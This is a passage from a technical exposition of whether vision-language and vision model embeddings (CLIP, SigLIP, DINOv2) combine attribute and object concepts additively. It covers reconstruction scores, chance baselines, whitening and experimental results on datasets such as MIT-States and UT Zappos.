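Dropping one vector per attribute, as described earlier, gives a basis only if the remaining vectors are linearly independent, which additivity doesn't guarantee. Suppose the vectors for red and sphere are both (1, 0), those for blue and cube are both (−1, 0), and u₀ is (0, 1). Every composite is then an exact sum, but the red cube and the blue sphere have the same embedding, (0, 1).

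Trager and colleagues show that when the embeddings span the maximum number of dimensions, swapping two colours throughout the grid amounts to a linear transformation that leaves the shape vectors unchanged. The embeddings therefore satisfy a definition of disentanglement based on symmetries, which, unlike strict disentanglement, does not depend on the choice of axes.

### Why a trained model might add

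Nothing so far explains why training should produce such a regular arrangement. For models like CLIP, Trager and colleagues derive an exact condition from the way the model compares texts with images. Training treats the dot product of a text vector u and an image vector v as a log-probability, apart from a constant:

log p(text, image) = u · v + c.

Now let the texts be the labels of the grid. If the text embeddings are decomposable, the dot product of "red sphere" with an image is also a sum, and taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

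p(red sphere | image) ∝ exp(u(red) · v) × exp(u(sphere) · v).

The term for u₀ is the same for every label, so it cancels. One of the two remaining factors depends only on colour and the other only on shape, so colour and shape are independent given the image. Conversely, if they are independent given every image, each log-probability is the sum of a colour term and a shape term. Each text vector and its additive reconstruction then have the same dot product with every image vector. If the image vectors span the space, the two must be equal, so the text embeddings are decomposable.

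Conditional independence concerns the uncertainty that remains after the model has encoded the image. Poor lighting may leave it unclear whether a ball is red or orange, but the answer doesn't affect the probability that it is a ball. If a blurred photograph shows either a red apple or a yellow banana, however, learning that the fruit is red settles that it is an apple. A decomposable set of labels cannot represent this dependence. If the only labels are "red apple", "yellow banana", "red banana" and "yellow apple", and "red apple" and "yellow banana" get equal probabilities, neither probability can exceed a quarter.

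The result leaves open why the model's probabilities should factor. To the extent that they do, it is presumably because training makes them resemble the probabilities in the data. The argument does not apply to DINO, which has no text encoder.

The same formula also limits what we can learn from angles. Trager and colleagues note that applying any invertible linear transformation to the text vectors, and a compensating one to the image vectors, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Such a transformation preserves sums but generally changes right angles.

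### Two weaker conditions

Exact independence is a strong condition, and Trager and colleagues consider two weaker ones. An image is mode-disentangled if the most likely value of each attribute is the same whatever the values of the others. For example, red is the most likely colour whether we assume the object is a cube or a sphere. For such an image, additive reconstructions give the same top label as the original text vectors, because if red scores highest among the cubes and among the spheres, it also scores highest on average.

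Order-disentanglement requires the whole ranking of an attribute's values to stay the same when the other attributes change. For example, if red ranks above blue and blue above green for cubes, the same must be true for spheres. If this condition holds for images whose vectors cover the unit sphere, the text embeddings must be exactly decomposable. Independence implies order-disentanglement, which implies mode-disentanglement. For attributes with only two values, order-disentanglement and mode-disentanglement are equivalent.

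We can test this by treating the four vectors above as text embeddings. An image with the vector (1, 0.5) has dot products of 2.5 with red cube, 3.5 with red sphere, 0.5 with blue cube and 2.5 with blue sphere. The image is mode-disentangled because red scores higher than blue for both shapes, and sphere scores higher than cube for both colours. The reconstructions also rank red sphere first, with 3.75. An image with the vector (1, 1.5) is not mode-disentangled, because red scores higher for cubes but blue scores higher for spheres. The original vectors rank blue sphere first (7.5 against 6.5 for red sphere), while the reconstructions rank red sphere first (7.25 against 6.75 for blue sphere).

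So additive labels can classify many images correctly even when the embeddings are not additive, because good classification requires only the most likely values to be stable, and only for the test images. The condition that forces exact additivity is hard to meet in practice, since a model's image vectors do not cover the whole sphere. The average angle between CLIP's image embeddings and their mean ranges from 28 to 45 degrees across four datasets, and no embedding is more than 81 degrees away, according to the supplement to *Not Only Text*, a study of image embeddings by Berasi and colleagues.

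### Experiments with CLIP's text embeddings

Trager and colleagues tested additive labels on two collections of photographs, each labeled with an attribute and an object. MIT-States combines 115 adjectives with 245 objects, as in "sliced banana", and UT Zappos combines 16 materials with 12 types of shoe. Classifying with CLIP normally requires a text vector for every pair, such as "image of a sliced banana", or 28,175 vectors for MIT-States. With additive labels, an image's dot product with a pair's vector is the sum of its dot products with the adjective's and object's vectors, so 115 + 245 = 360 vectors are enough.

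One experiment compared the embeddings of full pair labels, such as "image of a sliced banana", with two simpler alternatives that use one vector for the attribute and one for the object. "Real words" are the embeddings of separate texts, such as "image of a sliced object" and "image of a banana". "Ideal words" are averages of the pair-label embeddings, so the vector for "banana" is the average of the embeddings of "banana" paired with each of the 115 adjectives.

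| Labels | MIT-States: pair | MIT-States: attribute | MIT-States: object | UT Zappos: pair | UT Zappos: attribute | UT Zappos: object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pairs | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| Real words | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

Ideal words beat real words throughout. They also beat the full pair labels on MIT-States, which is surprising because they only approximate those labels. This is probably because all 28,175 pairs are candidates for each image, though only a small fraction occur in the test set, and the embedding of an implausible pair may happen to lie close to an image.

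Later results from Berasi and colleagues support this explanation. They repeated the comparison on MIT-States with a different score, which balances accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs. Ideal words scored 2.5 and full labels 1.7 when every pair was a candidate, but full labels scored higher, 11.1 to 8.2, when only pairs from the dataset were candidates. Averaging therefore seems to suppress the quirks of odd labels but also to lose some real information about particular pairs.

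### Text that is additive before training

Classification is an indirect test, and Trager and colleagues also measured the reconstruction error. The average squared distance between a pair label's embedding and its additive reconstruction was 0.23 for MIT-States and 0.16 for UT Zappos, compared with 0.78 and 0.58 between the embeddings of two pair labels. An encoder with random weights had smaller errors, 0.04 and 0.10, but its embeddings were also much closer together, with average distances of 0.10 and 0.14. As a fraction of the average distance between embeddings, the error was smaller in the trained encoder, at 0.29 against 0.40 for MIT-States and 0.28 against 0.71 for UT Zappos.

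These published figures may not all be squared distances, so only the comparison between the two encoders seems safe to use. If they were all squared distances, they could be converted to R², since the variance is half the average squared distance between two embeddings. But for the random encoder on UT Zappos, this would give a variance of 0.07 and an error of 0.10 for the best additive fit. The error of the best fit can't exceed the variance, because the overall mean alone gives an error equal to the variance.

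The random encoder does fairly well because "red car" and "red house" share a word, so their embeddings are related even before training. When the texts shared no words, Trager and colleagues found the structure only in the trained encoder. The embeddings of "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" formed a rough prism in the trained encoder but not in the random one, and countries and their capitals showed the same contrast. A follow-up, *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024), confirms that additive structure exists from the start when attributes match the units of text the model processes, and otherwise emerges with training. In one of its examples, training destroyed the initial structure. An additive grid of text-label embeddings is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how colours and shapes combine.

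Additivity also fails for idioms, as one would expect. Grids that contained idioms such as "cold shoulder", "big apple" and "black friday" had larger residuals than grids of ordinary phrases.

"Green house" is a milder case, which Trager and colleagues illustrated with the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they gave it the prompt "a photo of a green house", "house" influenced the meaning of "green" in the images. They then computed ideal words from five colours and four objects, and replaced the prompt's representation with the sum of the mean, "green" and "house" vectors. The new images showed green-coloured houses, because the vector for "green" now reflected how the word combines with most objects. When they computed "green" from "house" alone and amplified it, the buildings looked more like greenhouses.

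These sums used a longer internal representation of the text, from before the last layer of the encoder, so the pictures aren't direct evidence about CLIP's shared embedding space. Adding a third attribute to the sums worked for simple settings, such as "on the beach", but failed for "underwater" and "in a volcano".

### Removing an attribute, and mixing text with images

An additive decomposition can also help a classifier ignore an attribute. In the Waterbirds dataset, classifiers must tell waterbirds from landbirds but tend to rely on whether the background is water or land. For each bird label, Trager and colleagues averaged the text embeddings of the label combined with several background descriptions, so that the background cancelled out. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background rose from 45.3% to 64.6%, and average accuracy rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. In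 CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour regardless of gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to 83.9%, while average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.5%.

A more elaborate method of correcting text labels did better in the worst group on Waterbirds (68.8%) and worse on CelebA (76.1%). The gains show that averaging over backgrounds is useful, but they don't require the embeddings to be additive. An average over backgrounds will usually favour neither background, even if birds and backgrounds interact.

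Trager and colleagues relied more directly on equal shifts in a retrieval experiment, where the task was to find a photograph of a particular item of clothing from a description such as "a person wearing [this shirt] sitting on a couch". They embedded the sentence with the ordinary word "shirt", subtracted the average image embedding of shirts in general, and added the average embedding of five photographs of the particular shirt. This assumes that replacing a generic shirt with this one shifts the embedding by the same vector in every setting.

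The method's mean reciprocal rank was 37.0, on a scale where 100 means the right photograph always comes first and 50 means it always comes second. A method that trains a new word for each item scored 28.4, and the sentence alone scored 17.6. Without subtracting the general shirt's image vector, the method scored 22.1. CLIP's text and image embeddings are not well aligned, and taking the difference between two image vectors removes much of the mismatch.

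### From texts to photographs

One can write a label for every combination of attributes, and each label has one embedding. Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Only Text* that an image, by contrast, also contains a background and other details unrelated to its label, and that some combinations, such as blue dogs, hardly ever appear in photographs. In MIT-States, fewer than 5% of the possible pairs have training images.

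Curvature is another difficulty. CLIP embeddings scaled to length 1 lie on a sphere, and the sum of two points on a sphere is usually not on it. Berasi and colleagues therefore add vectors in the tangent space, the flat space that touches the sphere at one point. It is like a flat map of the Earth centred on one city. Straight lines through the city are the shortest routes on the globe, distances from the city are exact, and other distances are approximately right if the places are not too far away. The method, Geodesically Decomposable Embeddings (GDE), works as follows:

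1. Scale every image embedding to length 1.
2. Give each image a weight within its pair, so that the weights in each pair add up to 1. Images closer to CLIP's text embedding of the pair count for more.
3. Find the centre μ, the point on the sphere with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the images. No simple formula gives μ, but a few rounds of adjustment are enough (three to five in these experiments).
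4. Map each embedding u to the tangent space at μ. The new vector points from μ towards u, and its length is the angle between them. In symbols, Log(u) = θw/‖w‖, where θ = arccos(μ · u) and w = u − (μ · u)μ.
5. Average the tangent vectors within each pair, using the weights, to reduce the noise.
6. For each base concept, average the vectors of all the observed pairs that contain it.
7. To compose a pair, add its attribute vector and its object vector, and map the sum v back to the sphere with Exp(v) = cos(‖v‖)μ + sin(‖v‖)v/‖v‖.

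For example, let μ be (0, 0, 1), and let the tangent vectors for "red" and "sphere" be (0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0). Their sum is (0.3, 0.4, 0), which has length 0.5. The composite is cos(0.5) × (0, 0, 1) + sin(0.5) × (0.6, 0.8, 0), or about (0.29, 0.38, 0.88), which has length 1. In a flat space, the maps in steps 4 and 7 subtract and add the mean, and the definition becomes the one given by Trager and colleagues.

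Berasi and colleagues prove that their averages give the best additive fit in the tangent space when every pair has images. If some pairs are missing, the averages can be wrong even when the embeddings are perfectly additive. Suppose the red cube is at (2, 1), the red sphere at (2, 3) and the blue cube at (0, 1), and we have no images of blue spheres. The equal-shift test places the blue sphere at (0, 3). Averaging places it at about (0.67, 2.33), because the "sphere" average includes only a red object and the "blue" average includes only a cube. A least-squares fit to the three known pairs would give (0, 3).

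### Results for image embeddings

Berasi and colleagues projected the averaged image embeddings of small grids to two or three dimensions and plotted them. With one image per pair, the shapes were irregular, but with 30 they were close to a parallelogram for Waterbirds and a triangular prism for UT Zappos. The plots show that averaging removes noise, but they are weaker evidence of additivity because a projection keeps the directions with the most variance. It would remove a small departure from a parallelogram that lies in another direction.

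The main test was classification on UT Zappos and MIT-States. Each attribute-object pair, including pairs without training images, was represented by a composed image vector, and each test image was assigned the pair with the closest vector. The score was the area under the curve of accuracy on seen pairs against accuracy on unseen pairs. The candidates were the pairs in the dataset in the closed-world version and all possible pairs in the open-world version. The flat method followed the same procedure but added the vectors without allowing for curvature.

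| Test | Full text labels | Flat image sums | GDE image sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT Zappos, closed-world | 4.4 | 0.9 | 13.9 |
| UT Zappos, open-world | 2.3 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| MIT-States, closed-world | 11.1 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| MIT-States, open-world | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

GDE did far better than the flat method everywhere. It also beat the text labels easily on UT Zappos, but it had the advantage of learning from labelled training images, which the text labels don't use. Berasi and colleagues suggest that the results differ between the datasets because of the amount of data. UT Zappos has about 1,400 images for each material and 1,900 for each type of shoe. MIT-States has about 260 for each adjective and 120 for each object, and its labels are noisy.

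Accuracy on unseen pairs is more relevant to composition, because those labels can only come from addition. In the closed-world test, GDE's best unseen accuracy on UT Zappos was 55.9%, compared with 45.7% for text labels. On MIT-States it was 36.1%, compared with 45.3% for text labels. So the sums are close enough to the right images to be useful, but on MIT-States text descriptions of the pairs are more accurate.

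GDE lost its advantage over text labels with a SigLIP encoder, whose text labels were much better. In the closed-world setting, GDE scored 24.7 on UT Zappos and 11.9 on MIT-States, compared with 24.6 and 22.2 for text labels. The flat method scored 1.6 on UT Zappos and 3.6 on MIT-States.

The structure doesn't seem to come from using CLIP's text encoder in step 2. When Berasi and colleagues gave all images in a pair equal weight, CLIP's closed-world scores fell only from 13.9 to 13.6 on UT Zappos and from 8.6 to 8.2 on MIT-States. The text encoder could still have shaped the image embeddings during CLIP's training.

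### How much curvature matters

Berasi and colleagues conclude from the failure of the flat method that image embeddings are not close to additive in flat space. The size of the failure is puzzling, because in the example with μ = (0, 0, 1), flat addition gives (0.3, 0.4, 1), which differs in direction from the GDE result by only about two degrees. Some labels may be close enough together for two degrees to matter, but differences in length could also explain the failure. Longer vectors tend to have larger dot products, so flat addition would favour labels with longer sums, while GDE gives every label vector length 1. Scaling the flat sums to length 1 would separate the two explanations.

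MERU, a model with embeddings in a curved, hyperbolic space, gave a similar result. With maps suited to that space, GDE scored 4.7 on UT Zappos, against 0.7 for flat sums and 1.4 for text labels. On MIT-States, the scores were 3.3, 1.4 and 3.1, respectively.

### What the image vectors contain

On Waterbirds, Berasi and colleagues classified birds using only the object vectors. Worst-group accuracy rose from 44.4% with ordinary text labels to 86.4%, and average accuracy rose from 84.3% to 91.5%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.4% to 87.5%. Both worst-group results were slightly better than those of FairerCLIP, a method designed to remove such biases. Much of the gain probably comes from step 6, which weights every pair equally, however many images it has. The few waterbirds on land therefore count as much as the many on water, which solves the problem of an average "red" computed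 mostly from spheres.

Berasi and colleagues also fed composed vectors to a version of Stable Diffusion that turns CLIP image embeddings into pictures. The pictures generally showed both the attribute and the object, even for pairs without training images, such as "inflated boat". Multiplying the vector for "burnt" by larger numbers made a pizza look more burnt, so coefficients other than 1 can be meaningful, although the definition doesn't use them.

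Some combinations failed. The vector for "inflated" seemed to include a round object, and the vector for "boat" seemed to include water, so a boat in a desert did not come out as intended. Tiger plus horse came out close to a zebra, and dog plus forest close to a bear. Averaging over an incomplete grid is likely to produce links such as the one between boats and water, because the objects that happen to occur with an adjective affect its vector.

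### Scoring the parts without adding them

A classifier may not need to construct composed vectors. Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality with Primitives*, compared each image with the attribute vector and the object vector separately and added the two similarities. On MIT-States with CLIP, a balanced average of accuracy on seen and unseen pairs was 10.9% with this method, up from 9.4% with composed vectors. The method also gave better results for four other encoders and on two of the three other datasets.

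The two methods would be identical with plain dot products in flat space, since the dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. The difference must come from curvature and from how each method scales the vectors. Vaish and colleagues use cosine similarity for each part, so a long object vector no longer outweighs a short attribute vector. Their result is useful for classification, but it means success on these datasets doesn't show where the composite embeddings lie.

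The exception was UT Zappos, where the composed vectors reached 16.4% with CLIP and the separate scores reached only 8.0%. Vaish and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's narrow range of images and its close ties between materials and types of shoe. Rescaling the embeddings to spread them more evenly in all directions raised the separate scores to 13.8%, still below the 16.7% of the composed vectors. A variant that averages directly on the sphere reached 22.8%.

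Vaish and colleagues also applied the method to DINOv2, a later version of DINO. On MIT-States, separate scores reached 8.2% and composed vectors 6.6%. Text labels, which DINOv2 can use only through an added interface called Talk2DINO, reached 3.0%. DINOv2 embeddings do not naturally have length 1, and forcing them onto a sphere reduced the score of the composed vectors to 2.2%, so the right geometry depends on the encoder. Vaish and colleagues take the results as evidence that compositional structure can arise without captions. But Talk2DINO weights the parts of an image by their similarity to a text query before averaging them, so language may have influenced these embeddings too.

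## How much a reconstruction score shows

An additive model can explain some of the variance in any set of embeddings, even one with no additive structure. An R² therefore means little unless we compare it with the R² for unrelated vectors on the same grid.

### The chance baseline

Suppose each of the nine composites in the grid of colours and shapes has its own independent random vector. Each coordinate then has nine unrelated values. Subtracting their mean leaves eight degrees of freedom, because the deviations must add up to zero. The additive model can fit four of these, two for colour and two for shape. Random variation is spread equally across all eight on average, so the model is expected to account for half the variance. The same holds for every coordinate, so the expected R² is 0.50 regardless of the vectors' length.

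For k attributes of n values each, the same count gives

expected R² = k(n − 1) / (nᵏ − 1).

The chance score is 0.67 for a 2-by-2 grid, 0.18 for a 10-by-10 grid and 0.03 for three attributes with ten values each. A score of 0.6 would therefore be below chance for the 2-by-2 grid but far above chance for the three attributes.

Another way to find the baseline is to shuffle the real embeddings among the cells and fit the model again. On a complete grid, the average over all shuffles is exactly the value from the formula, whatever the embeddings are. Shuffling also shows how much the score varies by chance. In a 2-by-2 grid, R² depends only on which composites are diagonally opposite each other, so there are three possible scores. For the four-vector example, whose R² was 14/15, they are 0.93, 0.67 and 0.40. The true arrangement has the highest score, but a random arrangement would match it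 a third of the time. A 3-by-3 grid has 5,040 distinct arrangements, so a random arrangement is much less likely to get the top score.

### Predicting a composite left out of the fit

The additive model has an advantage in these calculations because it is fitted to the same composites it reconstructs. To remove this advantage, we can leave out one composite, fit the model to the others and predict the missing one.

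Random vectors do badly on this test. In a 2-by-2 grid, the prediction for the blue sphere is blue cube + red sphere − red cube. If every coordinate of every vector is random with mean 0 and variance 1, the prediction has variance 3 and its expected squared error is 4. Guessing the mean, 0, gives an expected squared error of 1, so the ratio of the two errors is 4. The ratio is 2.25 for a 3-by-3 grid and 1.23 for a 10-by-10 grid. In general it is 1/(1 − p/N), where N is the number of composites and p = 1 + k(n − 1) is the number of independent vectors in the model. In practice we don't know the true mean and would guess the average of the remaining composites, which lowers the first two ratios to 3 and 2.

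In the four-vector example, the prediction for the blue sphere is (0, 1) + (2, 3) − (2, 1) = (0, 3), but its actual embedding is (0, 5). The error has length 2, four times the residual in the full fit, and is the same length whichever composite is left out. The four squared errors add up to 16, compared with 26.7 when each prediction is the average of the remaining three embeddings. So addition reduces the squared error by 40%, although the full fit has an R² of 0.93.

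*Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* applies this kind of test to text. The researchers used 2,458 sentences from dialogues, such as a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema. Each sentence was labelled with the concepts it contained (location, genre and so on). The researchers averaged the embeddings for each of the 90 combinations of concepts, left out one combination at a time, and predicted its average from the rest. They also checked whether the correct average was among the five closest to the prediction. As a control, they repeated the test 100 times with shuffled labels.

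| Encoder | Cosine, true labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | In closest five, true labels | In closest five, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| GPT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

Llama has the highest cosine similarity but gains the least over shuffled labels. The most extreme case was an untrained BERT language model, with a cosine of 0.9884 for true labels and 0.9882 for shuffled ones. The researchers conclude that its embeddings do not capture conceptual relationships. However, the correct average was among the closest five 44% of the time, the same as after a million training steps. Shared words are probably the reason, as with CLIP's untrained text encoder.

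A reconstruction can also beat every shuffle by only a small margin. When the researchers predicted word embeddings from roots and suffixes (such as weight + y + ly for "weightily"), the error was 39.85, and the lowest error with shuffled labels was 43.91. The result is statistically significant, but the error is only 9% lower.

### Averages or single images

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) describes a training set of 768 images, with eight labelled combinations each shown in 8 positions and 12 rotations. If the additive model has no vectors for position and rotation, their effects count as error in a score computed on individual images, but not in one computed on the average representation of each combination.

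R² can be much higher on averages than on single images. Suppose the additive model has an R² of 0.90 on the averages, and the images within a combination vary four times as much as the averages do. The R² on single images is then 0.18. The higher score is appropriate for judging how well the labels predict the typical embedding of a red sphere, and the lower one for judging how well they predict the embedding of a particular picture. If each average covers only a few images, it still contains some of the variation within its combination. This acts like a random vector added to each average and pulls the score towards the chance baseline.

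### The choice of distance and composition function

Andreas let researchers choose the distance and the composition function in tree reconstruction error (TRE), and both choices can change which encoder looks more compositional. Wu and Goodman (2019), in *Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning*, computed TRE for four image encoders on pictures of coloured shapes. They gave each colour, shape, size and position a vector, used either a linear function or a small neural network to combine these into a vector for each object, and averaged the object vectors in each scene. Two encoders had learned from images alone, one in a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses and rebuilds images, and the other in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images. The other two had also learned from captions.

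| Encoder | Linear, sum of absolute differences | Linear, straight-line distance | Two-layer network, straight-line distance | Three-layer network, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, images only | 21.5 | 4.47 | 2.81 | 2.61 |
| GAN, images only | 19.5 | 4.61 | 2.40 | 2.24 |
| VAE with captions | 16.2 | 3.69 | 1.96 | 1.84 |
| GAN with captions | 10.4 | 2.05 | 1.87 | 1.62 |

The first VAE's error falls from 4.47 to 2.61 without any change to the encoder, and its rank also changes. With linear composition, its error is lower than the image-only GAN's on straight-line distance but higher on the sum of absolute differences. With either neural network, its error is higher on straight-line distance too. The encoders trained with captions have lower errors than the others under every choice of composition function and distance measure, which is better evidence than any single column.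 But these are raw distances, which also depend on how widely each encoder spreads its embeddings, so each encoder needs its own baseline.

### Whitening and projection

R² adds up variance over all directions, so a few directions with large variance can determine the score. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first is perfectly additive with variance 99, and the second is pure noise with variance 1. The R² is about 0.99, even though half the coordinates are noise.

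Whitening removes this imbalance by rescaling the embeddings along uncorrelated directions so that each direction has a variance of 1. R² then becomes the unweighted average of the directions' scores, or about 0.5 in this example. Whitening is linear, so exact sums remain exact sums. The whitened R² also stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the embeddings, including those that leave CLIP's probabilities unchanged.

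Uselis and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with two artificial sets of embeddings in the plane. In one, a strong attribute hides noise in the other direction, and whitening lowers R² from 0.813 to 0.509. In the other, the embeddings contain no information about the second attribute, yet R² is 0.991 before whitening and 0.564 after. Whitening doesn't reduce the score to zero because one of the two directions is still reconstructed almost perfectly. An encoder that ignores one of its two attributes can therefore still have a whitened R² of 0.56.

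A drawback of whitening is that it gives faint noise the same weight as everything else. If an embedding has 768 coordinates and its additive structure occupies 40 directions, the whitened R² may be only about 0.05. Uselis and colleagues therefore project the embeddings first, by training a linear readout for every base concept and keeping only the part of each embedding in the span of the readouts' weight vectors. This removes background details and other information that the readouts don't use, and leaves at most 49 dimensions for a dataset with 49 base concepts.

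The score describes only the part of the embedding that the readouts use. If that part has 5% of the total variance, even a perfect score leaves the other 95% unexplained. Projection may also inflate the score, because training selects directions in which the attribute values separate, and some of that separation may be due to chance. When an embedding has more coordinates than there are training images, readouts can usually separate even random vectors. Uselis and colleagues varied the share of combinations used to train the readouts. R² rose with this share, then levelled off until the share approached 100%, when it jumped. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so comparisons between models seem more reliable than the absolute values.

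### A survey of pretrained vision models

Uselis and colleagues used this projected and whitened R² to survey models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on three datasets. PUG-Animal contains computer-generated animals in various settings, dSprites contains simple flat shapes, and MPI3D contains photographs of objects in a controlled scene. Each combination of values has one image, so the scores are for single images. The last column below shows the degrees-of-freedom calculation for attributes with different numbers of values. Each attribute contributes its number of values minus one, and the total is divided by the number of images minus one.

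| Dataset | Attributes and number of values | Images | Chance R², unrelated vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal | background 64, animal 68, size 3, texture 3 | 39,168 | 0.003 |
| dSprites | colour 10, shape 3, size 6, orientation 10, horizontal position 10, vertical position 10 | 180,000 | 0.0002 |
| MPI3D | object colour 6, object shape 6, object size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, horizontal position 10, vertical position 10 | 64,800 | 0.0005 |

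The pretrained models scored about 0.4 to 0.6, and the baseline that Uselis and colleagues call random scored 0.12 to 0.42. Every model beat the baseline on every dataset.

The baseline is much higher than the last column because its vectors are related to one another. In their next experiment, Uselis and colleagues describe it as an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, an open version of a large CLIP model, with random weights and linear readouts trained on its embeddings. An untrained network still computes its embeddings from the pixels, and similar images tend to get similar embeddings. Two dSprites images that differ only slightly in position, for example, have most of their pixels in common. The baseline therefore includes any additive structure from the images, the architecture and the projection onto trained readouts.

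Scores of 0.4 to 0.6 are hundreds of times higher than unrelated vectors would get before projection, so the embeddings clearly have some additive structure. Their advantage over the untrained network, which is the comparison that bears on learning, is more modest. A model that scores 0.5 where the untrained network scores 0.4 may have gained little of its additive structure from training.

Roughly half the variance remains unexplained even in the directions that the readouts use. On dSprites, most of this missing variance must come from attributes that interact, as when a change of orientation shifts the embedding differently for different shapes. The six attributes determine almost everything in the picture, so unlabelled details can't account for much of it.

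Uselis and colleagues found that the residuals of a CLIP model and a SigLIP 2 model were spread over many directions, with none dominant, and concluded that the unexplained variance is not structured. But whitening partly guarantees this result. It gives each direction a total variance of 1, so the residual variance in any direction is at most 1. With an R² of 0.5, the residuals must occupy at least half the directions, whether they are noise or a regular interaction between attributes.

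Uselis and colleagues also ran the test on a fourth dataset, ImageNet-AO, which contains pictures of unusual adjective-noun pairs. They used the 80 most common adjectives and the 80 most common nouns, 3,243 images in all. They took the readouts from the text encoder rather than training them on the test images, and used a least-squares fit instead of averages because many pairs had no images. The untrained network scored below 0.1, close to the 0.05 expected for unrelated vectors given the degrees of freedom, and the trained models scored substantially higher. This suggests that the high baseline on the other datasets depends on their regular images, the trained readouts, or both.

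### Dividing the error by the error under random labels

In *Locality and Compositionality in Zero-Shot Learning*, Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019) built the baseline into the score by dividing the TRE for the real attributes by the TRE for random ones. A ratio of 1 means the real attributes reconstruct the embeddings no better than random ones do, and lower is better. Sylvain et al. argued that this was necessary because some encoders, such as VAEs, have embeddings that are easier to decompose regardless of the labels.

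They trained small image encoders on three datasets, CUB (birds), AwA2 (animals) and SUN (scenes), in which each class has a list of attributes, such as wing colour or habitat. They gave each attribute a vector, added the vectors for each class's attributes, and measured the cosine distance between the sum and the encoder's output. They then divided this error by the error with random attributes, so a ratio above 1 means that the real attributes fit worse than random ones. On CUB, the ratio was 0.761 for an ordinary classifier, 0.639 for a method that trains the encoder to find what images of the same class have in common, and 1.062 for a VAE. On AwA2, some VAEs had ratios above 1.5.

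Sylvain and colleagues then tested how well the encoders could be used to recognize classes absent from training, given only those classes' attribute lists. Encoders with a lower ratio were generally more accurate. The correlation between ratio and accuracy was −0.90 on CUB, −0.60 on AwA2 and −0.30 on SUN. Sylvain and colleagues attribute the weak result on SUN to its attributes, which are collected for individual images and averaged over each class, so they may not match a given image. The correlations do not measure the effect of composition alone, because an encoder that captures little information about the attributes will do badly on both measures.

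CUB also shows why an additive model should be fitted and evaluated on different classes. CUB has 312 attributes but only 150 training classes, so the model could probably reproduce all 150 class averages exactly, even if the attributes were meaningless. Sylvain and colleagues fitted the attribute vectors on the training split, so the reconstruction is a meaningful test only when those vectors are used to predict other classes.

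How the random labels are generated also matters. Real attributes differ in frequency and often occur together, as wings and feathers do. A newly generated random matrix has neither property, but shuffling the real attribute lists among the classes would preserve both and change only which class has which list.

### Controls for a convincing test

A researcher should choose the composition function and the distance before seeing the scores, and report results for both averages and single images. For the shuffled baseline, the researcher should shuffle the labels before training the readouts, then repeat the projection and whitening, because the formula for the chance baseline does not cover readouts that have adapted to the data. An untrained network with the same architecture is a separate control, preferably tested with several sets of random weights. Running the same analysis on the raw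 pixels would show how much additive structure is already in the images.

The left-out test has to suit the size of the grid. In a 3-by-3 grid, leaving out one composite is a demanding test. On dSprites, leaving out one image increases the error on that image by only about 0.02%, because the other 179,999 images determine the additive vectors almost completely. A harder test would leave out most of the combinations. If the embeddings were exactly additive, 44 well-chosen dSprites images would be enough to predict the rest.

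The readouts that show an encoder hasn't ignored an attribute should also work on new images, but they can't replace the reconstruction score. Uselis and colleagues constructed embeddings in which linear readouts classified both attributes perfectly, but their reconstruction R² ranged from 0.32 to 0.83.

Errors for individual composites are more informative than a single average. Uselis and colleagues ranked the PUG-Animal images by how well the additive model reconstructed their SigLIP 2 embeddings. The best-reconstructed images mostly showed clean scenes in which the animal, its size and its texture were easy to make out. Some of the missing variance may therefore come from images in which the model has trouble recognising the parts, rather than from a failure to combine them.

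## Composition as a weighted sum of orthogonal concepts

The additive model gives every base concept a coefficient of 1. A definition that allows other coefficients comes closer to the picture of concepts as basis vectors. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, call concept vectors R compositional if, for two concepts a and b that can be combined,

R(a and b) = w_a R(a) + w_b R(b)

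for some positive numbers w_a and w_b. They also noticed that CLIP's vectors for colours were roughly orthogonal to its vectors for shapes. They built this property into a method for finding concepts without labels, and offered proofs that link it to compositionality. The method does well on simple images, but the proofs establish much less than they claim.

### What the weights allow

As written, the definition lets the weights differ from one pair of concepts to the next. The earlier example with four vectors shows how much freedom this gives. That grid failed the equal-shift test, and the best additive fit left an error in every cell. After we subtract the mean, its concept vectors are (1, −0.5) for red, (−1, 0.5) for blue, (0, 1.5) for sphere and (0, −1.5) for cube. All four composites are then exact weighted sums:

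| Composite | Centred embedding | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| red cube | (1, −1.5) | red + ⅔ cube |
| red sphere | (1, 0.5) | red + ⅔ sphere |
| blue cube | (−1, −1.5) | blue + 4⁄3 cube |
| blue sphere | (−1, 2.5) | blue + 4⁄3 sphere |

Turning a cube into a sphere could move the embedding in the same direction for red and blue objects, but twice as far for blue ones. This is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis but not with the additive model.

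The example satisfies the definition easily because it lies in a plane, where any vector between "red" and "sphere" is a positive combination of the two. In a space of several hundred dimensions, the positive combinations of two vectors form a flat wedge. An unrelated vector almost never lies in that wedge, so the definition still excludes most arrangements.

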